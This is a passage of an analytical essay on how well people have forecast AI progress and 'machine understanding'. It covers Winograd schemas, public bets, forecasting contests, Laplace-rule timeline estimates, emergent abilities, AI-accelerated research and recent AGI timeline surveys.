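They offer several reasons for not crediting the models with common sense. Trichelair and colleagues had found that simple associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. For example, when a storm brings a tree down through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, "it" can be matched to the roof because people repair roofs far more often than trees. But such associations can't explain most of the success. A score of 90.1% means 246 correct answers, so even a model that got all 37 right must have solved 209 of the other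 236, or 89%.

Elazar and colleagues had stronger evidence. They attributed the high scores to lax scoring, leftover cues and information that had leaked from the training data. When they corrected for these flaws, the models' performance fell significantly. Their analysis covered models trained specifically on this kind of test problem, so it doesn't show how well later models do without that training.

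Kocijan and colleagues also argue that the test was too narrow. A person who knows that a large object won't fit into a small container can use this to pack a suitcase, follow a film or program a robot, but a model might use it only to work out what a pronoun refers to. The test's designers considered requiring an explanation with each answer, but decided against it because they had no clear way to grade explanations.

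The designers had declared in advance that success would require understanding, and they changed their opinion of the test when machines succeeded. A critic could accuse them of changing the standard after it was met, but Hofstadter had raised much the same objection to the test in an email to Davis in February 2011, when no system could do the task. He expected "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, told Morgenstern that year that a smart graduate student could probably crack the test. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

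The disagreement depends partly on what the model is supposed to understand. If understanding is an ability, a model that resolves nine in ten of these pronouns understands something about pronouns in short English sentences. But the designers wanted evidence of general common sense, which a few hundred sentences could never have covered.

### The phone on the table

In 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a language model would never learn some things, such as that pushing a table also moves the phone on it. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not know it.

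Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. The exact example soon became a poor test, since the interview was available as text. But models also reason correctly about many other physical situations, so LeCun's forecast was wrong about more than this one question. His mistake was probably to look for a text that states the fact. A model could learn that objects move with the surface they rest on from thousands of passages about waiters carrying glasses on trays and ferries carrying cars, even if no passage says so.

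LeCun kept the theory behind the forecast. In a later interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes. That is 50 times as much data as a language model's training text, which comes to about 2 × 10^13 bytes and would take a person 170,000 years to read. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because LeCun himself thinks a learner should discard much of the visual detail. But robots still have great trouble with wet glasses, so the failure of his example doesn't refute his broader view that text is a poor source of physical skill.

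### Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus has tied several of his doubts to dates and money:

| Forecast in dispute | Stake | Deadline | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk's 2022 remark that he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029 | Marcus and Vivek Wadhwa offered to bet $500,000 against it | 2029 | Open |
| Musk's 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any one human | Marcus offered a bet against it, which an investor offered to raise to $10 million | Around the end of 2025 | Missed, on any reading that requires general ability |
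| Miles Brundage's forecast that AI will be able to do at least 8 of 10 listed tasks | $20,000 from Brundage against $2,000 from Marcus | End of 2027 | Open |

In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) accused Musk of misleading the public about how much work remained. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus quotes Musk's later forecast that such AI would arrive "probably around the end of next year". That was too early. Months later, the best systems still scored close to zero on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which people can solve.

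Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, accepted much worse odds than Marcus in their bet. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a panel of judges decides the winner, and the loser pays a charity of the winner's choice. Brundage needs a 10 in 11 (91%) chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. At that probability, he would lose $16,260 on average.

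Those forecasters were less sceptical about the individual tasks. They gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel it had read before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's model has since produced many proofs in Lean, but formalizing its own proofs doesn't show that it could formalize any proof it was given. The January 2025 odds are too old to indicate who is likely to win now.

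Some of Marcus's other predictions would be harder to judge, such as that "pure" language models will still make stupid errors in 2029. Without a limit on the number of errors allowed, a single blunder could prove him right, and people may disagree about whether a model that uses tools still counts as pure. A small play-money market, Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, gave this prediction a 50% chance in March 2026.

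### What Hofstadter changed his mind about

Hofstadter had been a prominent critic of deep learning. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, many people found his criticisms of GPT-2 and GPT-3 convincing. In a 2023 interview excerpted in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he said progress had been so unexpected that it "caught me off guard". He thought AI might make humanity insignificant, and he found it traumatic to watch some of his core beliefs collapse. The human mind now seemed less complex to him than when he wrote his books about it.

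In The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he still calls it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities on the world. His change of mind is good evidence that the systems did things a well-informed critic had not expected. It is much weaker evidence that they understand, because he had no new test for understanding.

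### Where the sceptics were right

Sceptics have a good record when doubting short deadlines for human-level machines and when warning that one impressive result would not bring general ability. They have also been right more often about physical tasks than about text and mathematics. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes a bet that at most one of several AI achievements would happen by the end of 2025. These included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away without breaking any, in less than 120% of the time a person takes.

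Language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. That same year, the robot system V-JEPA 2 still couldn't reliably pick up a cup and place it, so it was far from being able to do the dishes, though one system can't represent the whole field.

### Contests with the forecasts written down first

Famous predictions don't reveal how good forecasters usually are. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports the first results:

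| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2, recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best score on the MATH benchmark in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% in 2022, but it reached 50.3%. Google's Minerva model set that record on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had released Minerva a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much more accurate. The longer-term forecast would still have been wrong, because forecasters didn't expect scores above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even the 2025 forecast was too optimistic.

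The contest's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of the miss. Steinhardt therefore also paid Samotsvety, a respected group, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The group gave only a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the actual 2022 score.

Some forecasts for the next year were close. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that he had published his own forecasts with his reasons. The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range, and the best MMLU score was slightly above the middle of his range for that test. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were about as accurate. But in a separate tournament, superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions, had at first given a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Models passed 55% a year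 early. AI experts in the tournament did better, though some may already have known about Minerva when they answered.

Expert panels still seem to expect too little progress in AI. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. The median forecast for the best 2026 score on a hard coding benchmark was 14%, while a system had already scored 33%. The two figures may come from different sets of problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

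According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably reached that level, at least on the institute's own benchmark. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws largely on Metaculus's analyses, still puts professional forecasters ahead. Cowen's forecast was closer either way, but the disagreement between the two reports shows how much the result depends on the test.

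### Predictions of human-level AI

Most forecasts of human-level AI name a date that hasn't arrived. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) collected 95 forecasts and found that the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead. It also concluded that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts.

The comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The two researchers had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and they accept that this was a mistake. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were therefore on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

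| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the numbers are small. AGI researchers may be more optimistic because they know more, or because optimists are more likely to choose that work. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, or that any group is accurate. In their 2014 case studies, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgment.

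### Do the famous cases mislead?

People remember striking failures. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 forecasts are wrong, and that writers retell one in 20 of those but only one in 200 of the 800 that are right. Readers hear of ten failures and four successes, and may conclude that forecasters are wrong 71% of the time when the true figure is 20%.

Something like this probably happened with early AI. Public predictions from before 1980 were mostly too optimistic. But a 1970s survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people, and suggests that most computer scientists then didn't expect human-level AI by 2014, and it hadn't arrived by that year. Armstrong and Sotala's database appears to count the whole survey as one prediction.

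Contests reduce this problem, because the organizers choose the questions before they know the answers. But they give only limited support to the idea that forecasts of scores are generally too low. The 2022 results for MATH and MMLU both came from rapid progress in language models, so they aren't two independent surprises. Scores on the altered images rose more slowly than expected, and Steinhardt's 2023 forecasts were roughly right. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes forecasters who expected AI to close most of its gap with the best human results on an AI research benchmark within a year. Partway through 2025, a model had passed the median human expert, though not the best. The evidence does show that forecasters tend to underestimate scores on exams and mathematics, particularly just after a new method appears.

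A fairer record requires forecasts that include probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* lists ten tasks that AI might do by the end of 2026, five with a chance of about 80% and five with about 20%. If those percentages are right, about five of the ten should come true, and many more would mean that the percentages were too low. At a check in mid-2026, though, a prediction about a math journal that had seemed clearly fulfilled turned out to be ambiguous.

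Forecasts that some achievement would require understanding have also fared poorly, but far fewer of them are on record. The Winograd schemas and Hofstadter's chess prediction are both famous because they failed, and nobody seems to have kept a complete list of such forecasts. They are also harder to score, because anyone can check that a model answered 246 of 273 questions correctly, but a judgment that it did so without understanding depends on the judge's account of understanding.

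## Why is such a breakthrough hard to forecast?

Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because they already know the laws that produce it. Nobody knows comparable laws of discovery, and Karl Popper argued that nobody could. His argument appears in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which he directed against thinkers who claimed to know where history was heading. Mises Wire gives it in three steps:

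1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

Predicting an invention in detail requires inventing it. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, he describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and so invents it. Similarly, anyone who could describe exactly which training method will let machines understand could start using it today.

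The argument applies only to the content of a discovery, so other things can still be predicted. A patent office can estimate how many patents it will grant next year without knowing what anyone will invent. MacIntyre's forecaster could also have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, without mentioning wheels. Some breakthroughs are also partly known in advance. Researchers had trained neural networks for decades before they had enough data and computing power to make them work well, and a method proposed today might also start working well years later.

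Estimating how often such breakthroughs happen requires a list of similar past events, and predicting their results requires a description that people can check.

### An event that nobody has defined

Since people hold different accounts of understanding, a forecast of "machine understanding by 2030" might never come true or false.

Forecasts of AGI often don't define it. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, made nine predictions in October 2026, and the last was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it came without a definition, although the report grades its own predictions a year later. Of the previous year's ten, the report counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Its rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions.

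Forecasters can reply by writing a resolution criterion. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* asks for a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a former competition for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas
- match the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
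- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice take a vote.

A precise criterion can fail to measure what its author cared about. The Winograd schemas, for example, turned out to be a poor test of common sense. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria, because it is the only one with an opponent who tries to expose the machine. Somebody also has to organize such a test, so the question could stay open long after a system was able to pass.

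### Recognizing a breakthrough afterwards

Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper mainly about machine translation. Their system scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, more than 2 points above the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight processors. They also planned to try the design on images, audio and video.

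In December 2017, a well-informed reader of "Attention Is All You Need" could reasonably have called the Transformer a good improvement in translation. Its wider importance came from what others did with it, such as GPT and BERT in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020. If someone had asked in January 2017 whether a breakthrough would happen that year, a fair judge could not have answered at the end of the year, because that later work didn't exist yet.

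An achievement is often easier to recognize than a breakthrough in methods. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had prepared with Claude. By November 27, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks, and the proof had passed the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet accepted it. Even so, it should be fairly clear within months whether a forecast that AI would help prove the hypothesis was right, while it may take years to settle whether the methods behind the proof were a breakthrough, as it did with the Transformer.

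### Counting the years without success

A forecaster who has no idea how the breakthrough will come can still estimate its probability from the number of years without one, using Laplace's rule of succession. The rule treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every possible chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2).

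AI research became a field in 1956, so in 2026 n is 70 and the chance for next year is 1/72. To get the chance for ten years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure:

71/72 × 72/73 × ... × 80/81 = 71/81 = 0.88

That leaves a 12% chance of at least one success. The general formula for the next m years is m/(n + m + 1).

Someone could equally start the count in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin and deep learning began to take over the field. Then n is 14, and the chance of success within ten years is 10/25, or 40%. That is more than triple the earlier result, although both forecasters know the same facts about AI.

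The estimate also depends on whether such a breakthrough has already happened. People who regard the Transformer, or reinforcement learning on checkable problems, as the breakthrough would count one success and ask about the chance of another. With one success in n years, Laplace's assumptions give a chance of 1 - n(n + 1)/((n + m)(n + m + 1)) of another in the next m years, which is 23% counting from 1956 and 65% counting from 2012.

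Slow recognition also makes forecasting harder. If it takes five years to recognize a breakthrough, we can't yet be sure that there was none after 2021. If we count only the nine years from 2012 to 2021 as failures, the rule gives a one-in-three chance (5/15) that the breakthrough has already happened unrecognized.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argues that the main fault of Laplace's rule of succession is its starting point. Before any evidence, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Few people familiar with ambitious research would have given AGI those odds in 1956. Davidson replaces the 50% with a "first-trial probability" based on comparable projects. One comparison is with 11 ambitious technologies that scientists set out to build, which had a median completion time of 75 years. He favors a first-trial probability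 between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there has been no success, the formula becomes m/(n + m + N - 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Here are the chances of success in the ten years after 2026:

| Start of the count | Laplace, no success yet | Laplace, one success | 1/300, no success yet | 1/300, one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
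| 1956 | 12% | 23% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| 2012 | 40% | 65% | 3.1% | 6.1% |

With Davidson's central value of 1/300, it hardly matters when the count starts. The result depends instead on that value, which is a judgment about AGI. Someone who would count an advance the size of the Transformer as a breakthrough should choose a much higher value, since such advances must be more common than AGI.

The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. In 2021, Davidson's central inputs gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when each calendar year was a trial, 8% when trials were based on the amount of research, and 15% when they were based on computing power. The last two were higher because he expected research and computing power to grow quickly, which would mean more trials each year. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

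Davidson acknowledges that his method leaves out evidence of how close AI is to the goal. Counting calendar years gives the same answer in 2026 whether models have started proving theorems or have not improved since 2021. He offers the result as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, and nearly all the disagreement on a question like this one is about how far to adjust it.

### When steady progress looks like a jump

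The usual evidence for adjusting such an estimate is a trend in test scores, but a steady improvement can stay invisible in the scores for years. Suppose that a task has a fixed number of steps, that every step has to be right, and that errors are independent:

| Chance of getting each step right | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
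| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

People who test only whether a system completes a 100-step task will see almost nothing but failures until each step is about 99% reliable, and then a rapid rise in successes. They may announce a breakthrough even though tests of single steps would have shown progress all along.

The dispute over "emergent abilities" raises a similar problem. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on multi-digit arithmetic, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters.

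Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, its arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size. In a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

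Wei and colleagues had already suggested that strict scoring might partly explain the jumps. The jumps are still real for anyone who uses the models, because a proof with one false step is invalid and a bank can't use a sum that is nearly right. In 2024, Du and colleagues also reported that some abilities stayed at chance level until a model's pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring.

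Schaeffer and colleagues' finding helps forecasters only if they know in advance which smaller steps make up an ability and can measure them. For addition, the digits are an obvious choice. Nobody has a comparable list for understanding, so a forecaster wouldn't know whether a system that keeps failing gets each step right with probability 0.8 or 0.98.

Other technologies have sometimes advanced in large, sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, compared sudden advances with the trend before them and found ten that clearly brought more than a century of progress, at the earlier rate, at once on some measure. It also found 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The first nuclear weapons were one of the ten, for their explosive power relative to weight. Another was a ceramic material that in 1987 sharply raised the highest known temperature for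 superconductivity. The investigators searched for likely cases, so their list doesn't show how often large jumps happen.

AI Impacts also examined AlexNet and found that it didn't put image recognition more than ten years ahead of trend, although the comparison had only two earlier years of contest results to draw on. If that is right, one of the most important events in modern AI had a fairly modest effect on the scores. A forecaster who watches only for a break in the curve could miss a new method, or mistake the crossing of a threshold for a new method.

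### What if AI does the research?

All these methods become less reliable if the pace of research itself changes. Suppose that a breakthrough needs ten more advances and that the first will take a year. If each later advance also takes a year, the breakthrough is ten years away. If AI shortens each advance by 20% compared with the one before, it is four and a half years away. If ideas get harder to find and each advance takes 20% longer than the one before, it is 26 years away. Small differences in this percentage affect the forecast more than almost anything else, and the percentage is difficult to measure.

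The most detailed attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that an index of test scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone.

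The size of this effect is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to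 tell exactly how much.

AI progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

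Naam's main evidence comes from tasks that employees of AI companies give to AI. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. His estimates are strong evidence against the idea that AI can already run research projects alone, but weaker evidence against AI speeding up research, since a researcher who hands over dozens of short tasks a day may still get much more done.

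Researchers' impressions of how much AI helps them are not reliable evidence of its actual effect. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR's broader usage survey (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. People can misjudge even the direction of the effect. In a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) ran a follow-up with newer tools but judged its data unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speed-up too small. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty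 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems themselves are also becoming harder to test.

If research toward a breakthrough went twice as fast, the next ten years would count as 20 in Laplace's rule. The chance of success would rise from 12% to 22% counting from 1956, and from 40% to 57% counting from 2012. But METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and steady improvement of known methods could explain all of it. An AI that runs experiments quickly would bring a breakthrough closer if researchers have plenty of ideas and too little time to test them, but it would help much less if nobody has had the right idea yet.

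### What current forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In August 2026 its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the best human ones without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected such an AI in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as METR's report implied.

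Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also brought forward his predicted date for AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025 and two to three years away in October 2026. He uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

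The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050.

People often quote 2050 as the experts' forecast for AGI without mentioning the 80% chance that it arrives this century at all. Assuming it does, the experts gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers these to 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057.

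| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
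| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI meets the four criteria above | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI also passes a harder Turing test and assembles a model car, among other things | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
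| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions account for much of the spread among the earlier dates. The two Metaculus questions had similar numbers of forecasters, about 1,800 and 1,900, but their medians are four years apart. Their goals are very different, since one requires a robot that can assemble a model car and the other requires a program that can pass a math exam.

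The gap between the AI Futures Project and the institute's experts is much larger, and definitions don't explain it. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would also beat the 90th percentile professional at 90% of tasks, so the AI Futures Project is forecasting a more capable AI, which should arrive later. Yet it gives at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the experts' answers imply only about 20% by 2039. The institute's limit on cost and its requirement that most panelists agree could push the experts' date back a few years, but hardly decades.

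Timing explains some of the gap, because the experts answered six months before METR's report. But the AI Futures Project was already predicting much earlier dates than the experts that spring. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming at an AI company was mid-2028. Most of this disagreement therefore seems to be about AI itself, including how much automated programming will speed up everything else. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most forecasts over the previous 18 months had predicted progress that was too slow. This is a reason to doubt the later dates, but not to accept any particular early one.

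The wording also causes smaller problems. A footnote to the institute's article describes AGI as AI that exceeds top human performance on most non-physical tasks, which is stricter than the 90th percentile in the main text. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct an earlier report on the panel because of how it had framed a question that depended on the panelists' later opinions. Answers to such a question forecast what experts will say about AI, which can differ from what AI will do.

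None of these forecasts mentions understanding or requires a breakthrough. Several of Lifland and colleagues' forecasting methods just extend recent trends. Their forecast could come true with current AI techniques, and LeCun or Chollet could still say that the systems lacked something essential.

### Two questions about understanding

Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on knowledge from 1911 or earlier and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A success would be impressive because the answer is known but couldn't be in the training data. To ensure this, the developers would have to remove every later text, including modern footnotes in old books. Judges would also need to agree on how many hints to allow. A failure might only mean that too little text survives from 1911 or earlier.

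We can write two narrower questions with clearer answers, one about what a system can do and one about its internals. The thresholds below are partly arbitrary, but forecasters would know them in advance.

#### Predicting interventions in unfamiliar worlds

*By December 31, 2029, will one AI system correctly predict the results of at least 450 out of 500 interventions in 50 simulated worlds that examiners invented after its training ended?*

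- Every world has its own laws and at least one hidden variable. The system may run 100 experiments in a world before it answers ten questions about it.
- Each question has ten possible answers, and the simulator calculates the right one. At least half of the questions involve changes that the system didn't try, such as setting two variables at once.
- The system uses the same model and software in every world, without internet access or human help.
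- If nobody runs the test by the deadline, the question is void and doesn't count as a "no".

Guessing would give about 50 correct answers. If the questions were independent, a system with a true success rate of 85% would have about a 0.1% chance of getting at least 450 right.

This question fits Woodward's criterion because it is about what would happen if things were different. It doesn't cover counterfactuals about particular past events or physical skill, and it sets no requirement about history or experience. The system also receives a list of variables, whereas scientists often have to discover which variables matter. If the answer were "yes", we still wouldn't know whether the success came from a breakthrough or from training on thousands of similar worlds.

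#### Changing a law inside a model

*By December 31, 2029, will two research groups independent of the developer alter a language model's internal representation of gravity and correctly predict at least 90% of the resulting changes in its answers?*

- Each group publishes in advance which internal activity it will alter and which answers it expects. For example, it might change the law so that doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter.
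- The test questions cover at least three subjects, such as orbits, tides and weight on a high mountain, and they don't state the formula.
- Random changes of the same size produce the expected answers in no more than 10% of cases, and the group's own change leaves at least 95% of answers about unrelated subjects as they were.
- Both groups get these results with the same model.

If a model had only stored separate facts about orbits and tides, one alteration would be unlikely to change both correctly, so the question is a reasonable test for a model-based account of understanding.

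It covers only one law, however, and doesn't test whether the model can use that law in an unfamiliar situation. A "no" would be ambiguous, because the model might have a representation that the researchers' tools couldn't find. If the answer were "yes", the model could already have existed for years, so the date of the result would show when researchers found the representation, not when the shift that produced it happened.
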